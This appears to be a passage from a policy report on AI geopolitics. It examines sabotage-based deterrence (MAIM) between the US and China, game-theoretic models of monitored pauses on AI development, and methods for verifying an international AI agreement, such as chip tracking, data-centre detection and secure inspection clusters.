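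As a partial solution, MAIM could start with espionage and add inspections later, because security at most AI laboratories is poor enough that capable intelligence services can probably learn a lot without permission. This approach works only while security stays poor, and many American policymakers want to improve it to stop China from stealing models.

### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja think today's projects are very exposed to sabotage. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that a state couldn't easily put them underground. The chip supply chains are fragile. A developer could defend itself better, but the work would take time and resources away from the race.

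Abecassis is unconvinced that an attacker could do more than cause delay. Developers measure a model's performance constantly during training, so they might notice sabotage and go back to an earlier copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to wreck Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, and AI hardware is spread across different sites and companies. In the war games he has seen, the US and China do sabotage each other's projects, but both carry on more slowly. (A few war games are weak evidence, since players can only do what the designers and referees think plausible.)

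Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a similar doubt about physical attacks. According to Mazarr's summary in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hitting fewer targets might be enough if the most advanced work were concentrated in a few places, as much of it is now. But Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined state to rebuild what it lost, spread training over many sites, or build underground despite the cost.

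The value of delaying a rival through sabotage depends on which danger the attacker fears. China is thought to be roughly six months behind, so delaying American developers by six months could erase their lead and with it the fear of imminent domination. A delay does less to prevent loss of control, because the dangerous system would still arrive, and the world would be safer only if someone had used the time to learn how to control it. The repaired project might also be more secretive and rushed than the original.

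Delay may also be too weak to deter. Abecassis points out that a state pursuing permanent supremacy might tolerate a lot of sabotage to get it, so the attacker would have to threaten more than the project. That would mean relying on punishment instead of denial, which tends to be less stable and more likely to end in a wider war. He concedes that a cautious government might still hold back if it thought an enormous investment would probably be wasted.

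Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a state determined to press on. Such a state would have to divert money from research to defences. Threats tied to recursion could push it towards safer methods. And if it fortified its project, rejected talks and ignored milder sabotage, its rivals would learn how serious it was. But the security dilemma applies here too, because a state might fortify a project merely because it feared sabotage, and a rival could mistake this for a bid for supremacy.

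Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects could withstand cyberattacks and covert sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. People who want MAIM to work therefore have reason to keep AI infrastructure somewhat vulnerable. They might stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, and build data centres away from cities and military bases so that an attack would kill fewer people. The AI 2040 plan, a proposal for a verified slowdown, would even place compute within a rival's reach. But a weakness left open for a foreign government may also let in criminals.

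### Whether anyone would dare

Even if China could cripple an American project, fear of retaliation might stop it from trying. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack that did enough damage. China's leaders might accept some risk of American domination rather than risk such a response, and a missile strike would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack. The US could make them more reluctant by promising massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and hiding its progress. The threat of sabotage might therefore fail to deter the US.

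Companies train AI models every day, so bombing a foreign company's data centre for doing so would look like an outrage. The RAND critics call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others, and that its rivals would be acting in self-defence. They expect opinion to change as officials understand the stakes, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but opinion would have to change before the crisis for the threat to deter anyone.

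Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, puts rough numbers on these doubts. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if America alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China, if it did expect this, would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the US would then back down. Together, these estimates give MAIM about a 25% chance of working as predicted. They also imply a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the US doesn't back down, which could mean a war. These are one analyst's guesses, but if they are roughly right, MAIM could be dangerous without being a reliable restraint.

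### What a state gets for holding back

Rehman and his RAND colleagues object that a state that wants superintelligence is about as badly off if it stops as if it is sabotaged, because it loses the project either way. It might as well continue and hope that the attack fails. The objection has less force if the state would have to give up only especially risky methods, such as a recursion, and could keep the rest of its AI industry. It would then have good reason to give them up, provided that everybody agreed on which methods those were and its rivals reliably left everything else alone.

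Rivals might attack even a leader that had stopped well short of the red line, because a laggard would benefit from sabotaging it. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a state like Russia, with a weak AI programme, might prefer preventive war (an attack meant to stop a rival before it grows stronger) if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing their models. MAIM therefore requires some trust that rivals will refrain from attacking, even though it requires no trust in their promises about AI. A leader that doubts they will refrain has a reason to reach superintelligence quickly, before they attack. Mazarr notes that a state that did so could then prevent the attack altogether.

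Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. He argues that nuclear peace came from each side's ability to survive an attack and hit back, whereas under MAIM each side constantly threatens to strike first. He proposes that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Because promises wouldn't be enough between such rivals, he would also disperse and harden data centres, gather better intelligence, and keep America from falling far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict through resilience, in its case by making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

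These critics want to harden the data centres that MAIM's supporters want to keep vulnerable to rivals, largely because the two sides' forecasts differ. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, faster in some fields than in others, and thinks its advantages will often take years to become usable power. A state would then have little to gain from a sudden attack and plenty of time to adapt. If recursive self-improvement instead produced a sudden jump, hardened data centres would protect the project that other states most needed to stop. His plan also does more to counter a rival that seeks domination than one that loses control of its AI, though better defences at home might limit the damage.

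Hendrycks and Khoja say that objections to MAIM are often objections to the race itself, since states would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project even if nobody had named the strategy. This is their best point, and it fits Mazarr's view that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. But governments can make the temptation stronger or weaker, and adopting MAIM as a doctrine would encourage them to prepare attacks on rival projects and leave their own vulnerable.

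### A 60% warning

Suppose the American official receives a report, with 60% confidence, that a Chinese project has begun rapid self-improvement. The numbers in this example are invented. If the report is right and she does nothing, there is a 40% chance of Chinese dominance, a 30% chance of loss of control, and a 30% chance that the project stalls. She counts Chinese dominance as a harm of 1, and loss of control and a major war as harms of 3 each. A missile strike would have a 50% chance of stopping the project. It would also carry a 10% risk of a major war, whether or not the report was right.

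If she does nothing, the expected harm is 0.6 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 3), or 0.78. The strike prevents half of that but adds 0.30 in expected harm from war.

| What she fears from the project | Harm the strike prevents | Harm it risks through war |
|---|---|---|
| Only Chinese dominance | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Only loss of control | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Only the two fears together justify the strike. When she was deciding whether to race, one fear was a reason to race and the other a reason not to, but both are reasons to strike. With these numbers, she should strike if she is more than 46% confident.

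There is a 40% chance that the report is wrong. If it is, she will have bombed another nuclear power's data centres for nothing and run a 10% risk of a major war. Even without a war, China would have good reason to hide its next project, speed it up, and reject any American offer of restraint. The table leaves these consequences out. If they add more than 0.09 of harm on average, which is less than a tenth of the harm of Chinese dominance, the strike is a mistake. But if the report is right and she holds back, she gives up a chance to prevent 0.65 of harm in order to avoid 0.30 of expected harm from war.

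She might do better to wait. Suppose another month of spying would tell her for certain whether the report was right, so that she could strike only if it was. Waiting would then be the better choice as long as a later strike still had at least a 35% chance of working. The faster the recursion, the more reason she has to strike on poor evidence instead of waiting.

The official could also start lower on the escalation ladder. A cyberattack with a 30% chance of stopping the project and a 1% risk of war would reduce expected harm by a net 0.20, compared with 0.09 for the missile strike. This is a good argument for having a ladder. But a failed cyberattack would warn China, which could then move the work somewhere harder to reach and leave the official with worse options.

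A Chinese official with a similar report about an American laboratory could do the same calculation. If each side knew that the other might strike on a 60% suspicion, both would worry about how their ordinary research looked from abroad and might hide it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

### Substitute for an agreement, or its enforcement

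In this example, the official needs better information and time to use it. Threatening China does not reliably provide either, but an agreement with inspections might. MAIM could substitute for an agreement for a while if dangerous progress was slow and projects stayed visible and vulnerable, but it would be a poor substitute once projects were hidden or well defended.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty but that more stable ones include verification and enforcement. They describe MAIM's tools as "scaffolding" for agreements. Delaney likewise thinks that whether a standoff could last for years depends on verification, because a state that can't check its rival will be tempted to defect first.

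Abecassis suggests putting the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute, where monitoring is easier and an attack could do more to prevent dangerous AI. States would then also lose some of AI's benefits. Neither government seems likely to give those up just because its rival threatened to bomb an ordinary data centre, but either might if the rival accepted the same limit and inspectors could check compliance.

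An agreement would itself need enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. If two states had agreed on a limit and one of them shut out inspectors and crossed it, the other would have far better grounds for sabotage than a 60% guess about a line it had drawn itself. At least one draft treaty on superintelligence would allow action against violators.

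## How much detection is needed to deter a secret breakout

Washington and Beijing could keep an agreement to hold back without trusting each other, provided that each expected to lose by cheating. Both would fear a breakout, in which one party advances in breach of the agreement, probably in secret. No inspector can promise to catch every violation, but a government that wants to cheat may still comply if the risks outweigh the likely benefit. How good the inspectors have to be depends on how much a cheat could gain and how long its rival would have to react.

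### Three tests from the Cold War

American officials faced this problem in the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), their negotiations with the Soviet Union over long-range nuclear weapons. *Agreements Have a Clock* reports that a US government assessment from May 1989 distinguished three tasks: collecting information, judging whether cheating would matter strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

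The START treaty did a lot to monitor compliance. It combined satellite surveillance with data exchanges and twelve types of on-site inspection and exhibition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991). Assessing military significance is easier to neglect. The physicist David Hafemeister complains that the executive branch was supposed to assess arms treaties this way after START, but dwelt on smaller issues and never did.

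The month after the assessment, national security adviser Scowcroft (1989) told President George H. W. Bush in *Meeting With the National Security Council* that the American approach leaned heavily towards accepting no undetected cheating at all. According to an attached staff paper, this standard would cost a great deal and open America's own facilities to Soviet spies, and some of the proposed limits would still be impossible to verify with high confidence. The alternative was to detect any cheating big enough to give the Soviets an important military advantage, early enough for America to react. How big that is depends on how many weapons each side has left. In the paper's example, an illicit advantage of 500 weapons probably wouldn't matter if both sides had 10,000, but it might if both had only 1,000.

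The United States has used much the same standard to decide whether a treaty is "effectively verifiable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. *Verifying START*, an article in *Arms Control Today*, argued that START would meet it comfortably, because both sides would keep such large forces that only large-scale cheating could matter, which would be easy to detect.

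An AI agreement might leave less room for undetected violations. If the military benefits of AI build up over decades, a few months of secret progress would matter little, like 500 hidden weapons among 10,000. If a small lead can grow into a decisive advantage, those months would matter more, like 500 among 1,000, and inspectors would have to detect smaller violations sooner.

The third task matters because detection alone may not deter anyone. *The Verification Issue*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that the prospect of discovery had not deterred Soviet violations, including the installation of missile-tracking radars. The foundation was campaigning for a tougher policy, but its argument has some support. In 1989, according to Scowcroft's staff paper, the United States was refusing to sign START until Moscow resolved the dispute over an illegal radar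 at Krasnoyarsk. The Americans knew about the radar, but the Soviets had built it anyway. A government deciding whether to cheat will consider how its rival would respond to finding out, and whether that response could still stop the plan.

### The bet a cheat makes

Gan's agreement game combines the three tasks in one calculation. Two countries, a leader and a follower, consider stopping capability research while continuing safety research. The leader proposes an amount of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to comply or to advance in secret. If inspectors find a breakout within the response window, the period in which the other country can still restart its own programme and catch up enough to compete, the breakout becomes an ordinary race.

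Treat the US as the leader and China as the follower. Before the cost of monitoring, the payoffs to the American official are:

| | China pauses | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| She pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| She advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

(The 3.2 and the 0.6 apply if the country that pauses doesn't respond in time. China's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.)

These numbers are based on the assumptions that survival is worth 1 and control over the strategic future is worth another 4. The countries share that control equally unless one breaks out successfully and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances, and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country has a 90% chance of receiving 3, so its expected payoff is 2.7 minus 0.2, or 2.5. A country that breaks out successfully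 has an 80% chance of receiving 5, so its expected payoff is 4 minus 0.8, or 3.2.

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries advance and get 1.0. Now suppose that inspectors have a probability *q* of finding a breakout within the response window. If the official complies, she gets 2.5. If she breaks out while China complies, she gets 1.0 when they find it and 3.2 when they don't, or on average

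1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) = 3.2 − 2.2*q*.

Complying is at least as good when 2.5 ≥ 3.2 − 2.2*q*, which means that *q* must be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. (Monitoring lowers her payoff equally under both options, so it cancels out.) The inspectors can miss two breakouts in three and still deter them, even though nobody fines or attacks a country caught cheating. Its only penalty is losing its head start and ending up in the race that both countries wanted to avoid.

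Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make if somebody were cheating. The chance that they find nothing during a window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). To make the chance of detection at least 32%, *m* must be at least 0.383 ÷ *w*, where 0.383 is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5). With a 12-month window, that is 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout, but would have about a one-in-three chance of discovering it within the 12 months.

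### The 68% that get through

If China broke out despite this monitoring, it would succeed 68% of the time. The official can accept that only if she is confident that she has judged China's payoffs correctly and that it therefore won't try. If Chinese leaders valued a successful breakout at 5 instead of 3.2, they would cheat unless the chance of detection was at least 62.5%. They would also be harder to deter if they minded a race less, because they would have less to fear from getting caught.

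An official who finds this risk too high can demand more monitoring. To limit the chance of a successful breakout to 10%, inspectors would need 0.19 findings a month, about six times as many.

But each country can gain at most 2.5 − 1.0, or 1.5, from the agreement, and a government that had to spend more than that on monitoring would do better to refuse and race. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27*m*, so both will accept at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 findings a month. At the start of the pause, this gives them a 49% chance of catching a breakout in time. For them to afford the official's 90%, monitoring would have to cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

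An agreement can therefore hold only if enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive costs each country 1.5 or less. At the start, that monitoring costs 0.86, which leaves each country with 1.64, more than the 1.0 it would get in a race.

### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's takeoff model, China would initially need 12 months to catch up, so America would have that long to discover a Chinese breakout and restart. The pause freezes each country's AI capabilities, but both keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that began later would start from the same capability with much more compute, and would catch up sooner. After one year of full compliance, catching up would take 8.6 months, and after two years it would take 5.7.

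| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Monitoring cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

The necessary chance of detection stays at 32%, but the time inspectors have to achieve it shrinks, so each country has to buy more monitoring. The cost reaches the limit of 1.5 at month 18.9, when inspectors have 6.9 months to detect a breakout. At month 24 the countries could still deter a breakout, but both would rather race than pay for the monitoring. An official who only compared the two countries' best models would miss the problem, because America's lead would look the same throughout.

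A fixed detection deadline can fail for this reason. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to find any breakout within a year, which is barely soon enough for one that begins on the first day. If China cheats at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the deadline, but China caught up more than a month before they found out. Gan suggests a deadline that tightens over time, an earlier scheduled restart, or additional safeguards.

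The earlier restart could protect America even if nobody discovers a Chinese breakout. If a pause is due to end before China could catch up, America will still be ahead when it restarts. The countries could agree to a short pause and renew it, but a renewal at month 12 would have to last less than 8.6 months to give the same protection. America might still lose most of its lead, and China would have no such protection against an American breakout, since America is already ahead.

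### Making an agreement last longer

The last date at which cooperation is supportable depends heavily on the terms and on how quickly each side can act:

| Change from the main example | Last supportable month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
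| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Verified, matched safety research | 25.5 |

Halving the cost of monitoring helps the most, and nearly allows the agreement to last through the 36-month pause that Gan has in mind. After month 31.8, the scheduled restart would come before a cheating country could catch up, so the game no longer applies. If America needs two months to get its researchers and computers working again, the agreement could last eight months less, which is why the third START task deserves as much attention as the first. Since the window shrinks only because compute grows, limiting the supply of new chips during the pause would help keep it open, though it would also restrict ordinary uses of AI.

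In the main example, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. An agreement could require it to do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors checking that it does. Both countries would then be safer if they complied, while a breakout would be worth no more than before. In Gan's simulations, matching the leader's research lowers the chance of catastrophe with a completed 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, or by about a third. Cutting the game's 10% risk by the same proportion raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. A breakout is then less tempting, and each country can give up more to prevent one, so a window of 5.4 months is enough, instead of 6.9.

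The 10% was not measured, so the extra six and a half months are an illustration rather than an estimate. The term would still prolong the agreement even if checking the safety work made monitoring up to 27% more expensive.

### When the rivals are closer

A 12-month window may be too favorable to America. In Gan's variant with a nine-month catch-up time, which fits estimates of China's compute better, the agreement lasts only until month 8. If China matched America's compute, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. No agreement could then begin unless monitoring became cheaper, though halving its price would be enough.

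Chip controls could therefore prolong an agreement, or shorten it if they made China more self-reliant. In the variant where China's own research replaces about half of what it learns from America, an agreement can be supported no later than month 2.5.

The leader's advantage can also make the follower harder to satisfy. Gan assumes that each country would get half of the strategic control after a contested race, and that a mutual pause preserves those shares. If America would instead get 60%, China gains less from the pause but could still win everything with a breakout, so the agreement lasts less than three months. This result quantifies China's likely objection to a freeze that leaves it permanently in second place.

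China would also need protection against an American breakout. The main example assumes that China always has 12 months to respond, but America's compute grows during the pause too. If an American breakout became decisive after making as much progress as America would make in the first 12 months of full-speed development, China's window would shrink, and the last supportable date would move from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

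The second START task, working out how much cheating matters, is therefore crucial. The main example treats China as having won its bet once it passes America's frozen frontier. But if China cheated from the first day and America waited the full 36 months before restarting, China would pull ahead only temporarily. America would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, because China's own research is so much slower. China would therefore gain a decisive advantage from the breakout only if it could use its temporary lead to secure one.

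### Too much fear and too little

The threat to restart must also be credible. If the official learns that China is cheating, restarting is worth 1.0 to her and waiting is worth 0.6, so she restarts. But those figures assume that a race carries only a 40% risk of catastrophe. In Gan's simulations, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk. At that level, she would rather let China advance alone than join the race. China knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

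Less dangerous AI creates the opposite problem. If full-speed development by the leader alone carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a race carries a 28% risk. The threat to restart is then credible from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

So the official with both fears can rely on inspections backed by a threat to race only if her fear of losing control is moderate. Inspections aren't worthwhile if she is barely worried, and China won't believe the threat if she is terrified. However, restarting is the only response in Gan's game. China might find a threat to sabotage the offending project more believable than a threat to join a race that she thinks will probably kill everyone, though sabotage also risks war.

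### What a mutual pause would achieve

If both countries complied, the simulated chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world would fall as follows:

| Length of mutual pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None (both race) | 80% |
| 12 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 7% |
| 36 months | 2.3% |
| 48 months | 1.5% |

A 12-month pause by the United States alone does nearly as well as a mutual one, at 29%, so China's participation matters mainly because it lets the pause continue into a second year, when much of the remaining risk disappears. But the agreement in the main example stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, before the second year ends, though with matched safety research it would last just long enough.

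These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If both countries finish, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month mutual pause is 79% rather than 7%. The American system may well be safe by then, but China still has to get through the dangerous period with its slower safety research. So unless the official expects the winner to stop the loser, she should care a great deal about the quality of China's safety work. If both countries finish, giving China America's rate of safety learning lowers the risk after a 12-month American pause from 94% to 62%.

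If AI development at full speed took 36 months instead of the 18 in the main version, a 24-month mutual pause would leave a 26% risk even if the first to finish ended the danger. The last supportable date would hardly change.

### The race that remains

Even with enough monitoring, both countries may still race. At exactly 32%, the official does equally well by complying or cheating if she is certain that China is complying. If China is secretly racing, she gets 1.0 by racing too, but by pausing she gets 1.0 only if inspectors catch China in time, and 0.6 otherwise. At that level, any doubt about China's compliance is therefore a reason to race. Monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, and Gan shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that the two countries would reach it.

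More monitoring lets America and China cooperate with less confidence in each other. If they spent everything they stood to gain on monitoring, the payoffs above imply that each would comply at the start as long as it thought the other was at least 36% likely to comply. After a year, China would need to be 60% sure that America would comply, because a Chinese breakout would have become harder to catch in time. By month 18.9 China would need to be certain, so in practice the agreement might fail well before then. Gan doesn't model repeated renewals, so it is unclear how the governments would behave at month 12 if both expected the agreement to collapse at month 19.

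*Agreements Have a Clock* is a working paper that gives no evidence for the game's payoffs because none exists. Anyone can check the arithmetic by hand, but the dates also depend on simulated catch-up times and an invented price for monitoring. The dates are better evidence about which changes would lengthen or shorten an agreement than about how long a real one would last.

The game also assumes that every finding is true and public. Real inspectors would raise false alarms, and a government that restarted after one would end a working agreement needlessly. Spies might find a real violation that their government couldn't prove without revealing its source. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, whereas Scowcroft's staff also worried about what Soviet inspectors would learn. If letting China's inspectors into American data centres helped China copy American models, the inspections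 could shorten the response window they were supposed to protect.

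## Checking a rival without exposing secrets

An inspector who can tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement may also learn how to defeat that rival. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this danger is the main reason rivals so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. A deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Suppose inspectors need a 60% chance of catching a violation to deter cheating, but any access that gives them more than a 40% chance would also show them how to destroy the bases they visit. Then no level of access can deter cheating without exposing the bases to attack, so the states go on arming.

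If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. They could make the monitoring as close as they liked. The watching state would discover any cheating at once, so it would be no worse off than if it had never signed, and meanwhile both would save the cost of arming. Distrust alone therefore doesn't rule out an agreement. (Coe and Vaynman assume that the monitoring itself costs little, which may not hold for AI.)

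### The missile sensor

In the early 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over intermediate-range land-based missiles. The missiles were small and rode on mobile launchers, so satellites couldn't keep track of them. The United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it thought inspectors would study its other weapons. American officials then realised they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors might learn about American radar and stealth technology.

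In the second round of talks, which began in 1985, the Americans asked for close inspection of a single missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles also made there. The Americans knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. But both sides now thought inspections were safe enough, and the resulting INF Treaty eliminated the whole class of missiles.

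Political change, as well as the sensor, helped make inspections possible. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and the Soviet leadership concluded that its generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman herself argues in a 2026 book that political changes such as a new leader can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

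### What an AI inspector might learn

The danger from an inspection depends on what other secrets the state keeps at the inspected site. An AI data centre may hold at least three kinds.

An inspection could expose the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. An inspector who examines a missile can't take it home, but anyone who copies the weights has the model. An inspection could also expose the training method, since a valuable improvement may be simple enough for an inspector to remember.

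The last is military work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) observes that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and AI chips are an extreme case, since the same chips could run a chatbot or analyse satellite images of enemy bases. To prove that a military data centre isn't training a superintelligence, its owner might have to reveal what it is doing instead.

The nuclear deal with Iran avoided a similar problem. According to Coe and Vaynman, inspectors had extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants but none to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI agreement could exempt military data centres in the same way, but a government that wanted to cheat would then cheat there. Limiting the electricity supply to exempt sites would leave less room for cheating, because inspectors could check the supply without seeing any programs.

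The two countries would also risk different things. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a closed state more, because outsiders know less about it to begin with, and China is such a state. But American companies have the best models, so the United States probably has more to lose if model weights are stolen.

### Counting chips

Inspectors would find it easiest to check how many new AI chips the world is making and where they go. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They consider only whether this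 is technically possible. It would also require China's own chipmakers to admit inspectors, which they might not want to do.

Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the other 4.5 million to an owner, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. Inspectors would have to look for these when the agreement began, and tracking would then keep new chips from going missing.

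A chip register shows a rival how much computing power a country has and where it is. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider this much less sensitive than what the chips are doing. They concede that an enemy could use the register to choose targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, an example taken from Mauricio Baker's 2023 study *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The comparison is less reassuring if the two countries also practise deterrence by sabotage, because a country can't retaliate with a data centre as it can with a nuclear arsenal.

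### Finding data centres

Large data centres give themselves away through their cooling equipment and their appetite for electricity. Smaller ones look more and more like ordinary buildings. Here an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, serves as the unit of size:

| Size | Power | What an observer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100–130 MW | A power supply big enough for a town |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on a building of its size |
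| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can in practice detect data centres only down to about 10,000 H100s. They base this on a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small number of cases, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records could help, because data centres draw nearly constant power while most businesses don't. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories show the same pattern, and a 0.1 MW data centre is one of millions of similar customers.

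A government trying to hide a facility could also do better than these figures suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A site with its own generator wouldn't appear in the grid's records, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough electricity for 100,000 H100s.

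Satellite surveillance is already available and needs no permission, so an agreement that relied on it would reveal little new to a rival. Electricity records require cooperation and might reveal how busy a country's other industries are.

A missed site's capability depends on its size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of roughly 4 × 10²⁴ calculations for training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. If each H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a thousand of them would need just under four months to do that many. So a building that satellites would probably overlook could produce a model that would have been impressive in early 2025 but is far behind today's best.

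### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues divide this into two jobs, confirming that a company has declared its work accurately and kept it within the rules, and confirming that its chips did nothing else.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by having the company save copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data it used in between. They would then choose a few of those intervals, repeat the calculations, and see whether the result matches the next saved copy. They could look for undeclared work by measuring the electricity the chips use and estimating how much computing it represents. If the estimate is 100 units and the declared work explains only 70, the company has to account for the other 30. Inspectors could still miss a violation small enough to fall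 within the meters' margin of error.

If the inspectors did all this on their own computers, they would have the model and the method for training it. Baker and colleagues propose that the two countries instead build a small cluster of computers that both have secured, which would work more like the missile sensor. The company's models, code and data would go in, and only a verdict such as "pass" or "fail" would come out. This could make AI easier to inspect than missiles, because a computer can examine a program in full and report only the verdict.

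But both countries would have to trust the machine. Each would suspect the other's chips of containing hidden weaknesses, and Baker and colleagues expect a capable attacker to get past the security features in today's chips. The UK AI Security Institute has used similar technology for confidential safety tests with Anthropic. That is encouraging, but those tests did not have to withstand a superpower trying to deceive the tester.

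Research published in 2026 has solved parts of the problem. When inspectors repeat a calculation, tiny differences in how chips round numbers can change the result, and a cheat could pass off tampering as rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that inspectors can reproduce a modern system's answer exactly if they know certain key settings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check what a cluster runs without relying on a processor that both sides trust, though it leaves open whether the work is allowed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts from minutes to milliseconds the time needed to prove that a particular model gave a particular answer.

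That last method covers only the use of finished models, but training matters more to a halt. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that cryptographic proof of training still needs research and development, and that strong physical security for the hardware could take several years. An agreement signed next year would have to do without most of these tools or accept that a skilled state might defeat them.

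Governments could avoid many of these difficulties by switching chips off, though they would lose everything useful the chips would have done. An inspector can see that a machine is off without learning anything about its programs. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave doubt. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from between the world wars, when the great powers couldn't tell civilian industry from military preparation. The powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and checked the ban without inspectors, but none of them wanted peace enough to do so.

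### Watching the researchers

Better algorithms also advance AI, so an agreement might have to restrict some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support such restrictions, including interviews, search warrants, resident auditors, and AI programs that read a laboratory's code and report only violations. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, which is a manageable number to monitor.

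*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources such as spies, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year. The American financial regulator offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It is much less clear whether money would tempt staff in a secret state project, who may be loyal or frightened. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers' families.

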